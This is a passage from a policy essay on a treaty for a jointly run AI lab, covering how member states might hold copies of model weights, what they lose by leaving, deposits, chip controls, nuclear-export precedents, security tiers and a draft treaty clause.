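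Inspectors could still see whether the known site had shut down, whether its chips had moved, and whether the operator's public service had stopped. They could also ask former staff to swear that they knew of no other copy, and offer a reward to anyone who reported one. These steps would make it difficult for a state to keep serving the model to millions of people, but it could still keep a hidden copy for a few analysts. A secure hardware enclave would prevent this by never letting the state read the weights, if the hardware could withstand attacks by the state's own engineers.

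### What does a state lose by leaving?

Since the lab cannot take the copy back, its main hold on a member is the next model. A simple calculation shows how strong that hold is. It assumes that:

- the lab's newest model is worth 1 unit to a government in each half-year;
- a copy loses half its value every half-year;
- members receive a new model every half-year;
- the state that leaves does so just after a delivery and has enough chips.

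Over two years, the two choices are worth:

Staying: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4

Leaving with a copy: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875

The state that leaves gets less than half as much, and its total would never reach 2 even if it kept the copy forever. The result depends mainly on how much of its value the copy keeps each half-year, relative to the lab's newest model.

| Assumption | Value kept each half-year | Staying | Leaving |
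|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 50% | 4 | 1.875 |
| Progress slows | 75% | 4 | 2.73 |
| Progress nearly stops | 90% | 4 | 3.44 |
| The copy improves itself as fast as the lab's models improve | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| The copy improves itself faster than that | 110% | 4 | 4.64 |

Few members would have enough chips for the last two rows to apply to them. Slower progress is a more ordinary reason to leave, because members also have to pay to stay. If they contribute 0.5 units per half-year, staying is worth only 2 units, barely more than leaving in the original case. If progress then slows so that a copy keeps 75% of its value each half-year, leaving is worth 2.73 units and becomes the better choice.

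The totals also don't show when the gap between the two states opens. In the first half-year, both have a model worth 1 unit. A government that is planning a cyberattack for next month, or fighting a war, may not care what it will be missing a year later. Withholding new models is therefore a poor way to restrain a desperate member, though it is a good way to keep a patient one in the lab.

The treaty could require inspections and limits on use to continue after a state leaves, as the nuclear agreements do. But the state would have little reason to let the inspectors in unless it hoped to rejoin or still needed something from the other members.

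### Would partners punish an ally?

A deposit could provide such a reason. Each holder could place money with a neutral bank and forfeit it for breaking the rules or for keeping inspectors out after leaving. If progress slows and the contribution is 0.5, a deposit worth more than 0.73 units would make staying the better choice again.

A treaty could also restrict access to chips. Belfield would let a country import the most advanced chips only if it complies with international inspection. Forethought would shut a non-member out of all AI-related trade if it trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member, and a lab could apply the same penalty to its own members. An import ban works slowly because a state can still run its copy on the chips it already has. Controls built into the chips would work faster but would give whoever operates them great power over other countries'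 computers. Gomes would require agreement from several parties before anyone used such controls, as well as public logs and an expiry date for the powers.

Partners may be unwilling to use any of these penalties. American law requires the government to stop nuclear exports to a country that seriously violates its agreement, or that tests a bomb without being a recognised nuclear-weapon state. But the president can waive this requirement by finding that a cut-off would seriously damage American non-proliferation aims or security. The waiver stands unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it.

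The United States relaxed such rules for India, which tested nuclear bombs in 1974 and 1998 and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2006 Congress exempted cooperation with India from some of the usual requirements, and the two countries concluded an agreement in 2008. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, Washington also persuaded the other nuclear suppliers to make an exception, and later let India reprocess material supplied under the agreement. The United States made these exceptions because it cared more about having India as a strategic partner than about the precedent.

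Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows that allies sometimes punish one another, at least when their own secrets are at risk. The members of a joint lab would probably act against a partner that leaked the weights to a rival, but they seem less likely to act against one that secretly fine-tuned its copy to spy on a country none of them liked.

One remedy is to make the first penalty automatic, so that deliveries stop after a breach unless the members vote to resume them. A government that wanted to protect an ally would then have to find votes rather than just delay a decision. But a powerful member may use this mechanism for other purposes. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that tying access to safety rules can encourage cooperation, but also that strong states can use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones. The treaty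 should therefore list every breach that can stop a delivery and require the accuser to show its evidence to the inspectors.

### Tiers

Members could limit the risk by giving copies only to states with a good security record. This would remove the weakest sites, but it would also create the hierarchy that the claim to copies was meant to prevent, because large states with strong intelligence agencies would hold copies while the small members that most fear the host would get only API access.

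After the June cut-off, for example, an American letter restored access for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026), and the organisations approved at that stage were American. Ranking allies also has a practical drawback. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that shutting out allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence governments need in a shared crisis.

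A fairer system would publish the criteria, apply them to the host as well, and help members pay to reach the top tier. Several small members could share one certified site. That would leave fewer copies to guard, but each member would have to trust its neighbours instead of the host.

If a member drops a tier whenever it reports a leak, it has a reason to keep quiet, as the Dutch authorities did about Khan. The treaty should therefore punish late reporting much more severely than the leak.

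### A sample clause

A clause that combined these choices might read:

> A member may keep one copy of each model that two-thirds of the members have approved for copying. A named operator must hold it at a site that independent inspectors have certified within the past year. The host's sites must pass the same inspection. The operator may fine-tune the model for the purposes listed in this treaty, or for any other purpose with the members' approval. The operator may not pass on the weights, or any model made from them or trained on the model's answers, without the same approval. Inspectors may count chips, read records of chip use, test the model and interview staff at any time. The member must report a suspected leak within one day. If inspectors find a breach, or the member gives notice of leaving, the lab stops sending it new models. A member in breach also loses its deposit. Deliveries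 resume if two-thirds of the other members agree. These duties continue for as long as the member has the copy.

A small member would object that the clause does not bind all members equally in practice. The lab can stop sending models to Portugal, but it cannot withhold them from the state where it trains them. If the host broke the rules, its partners would have to seek votes and argue about evidence while the host went on using the newest model. The small member would also depend on a lab that could interrupt its access, a dependence that the United States, its most powerful partner, would not accept. An analysis from Fudan University describes a US policy under which no company or adversary may be able to disable or degrade the government's AI without federal approval.

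The host would object that nearly every sentence of the clause takes effect after the lab has given up control of the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that exporting advanced models risks theft or diversion even when the recipient is a vetted organisation in an allied country with strong export controls. If a copy leaked, the clause would let the members keep the deposit and withhold the next model, but the thief would still have the current one. The host might agree to copies of models it could tolerate losing, but those are probably not the models the small member is asking for.
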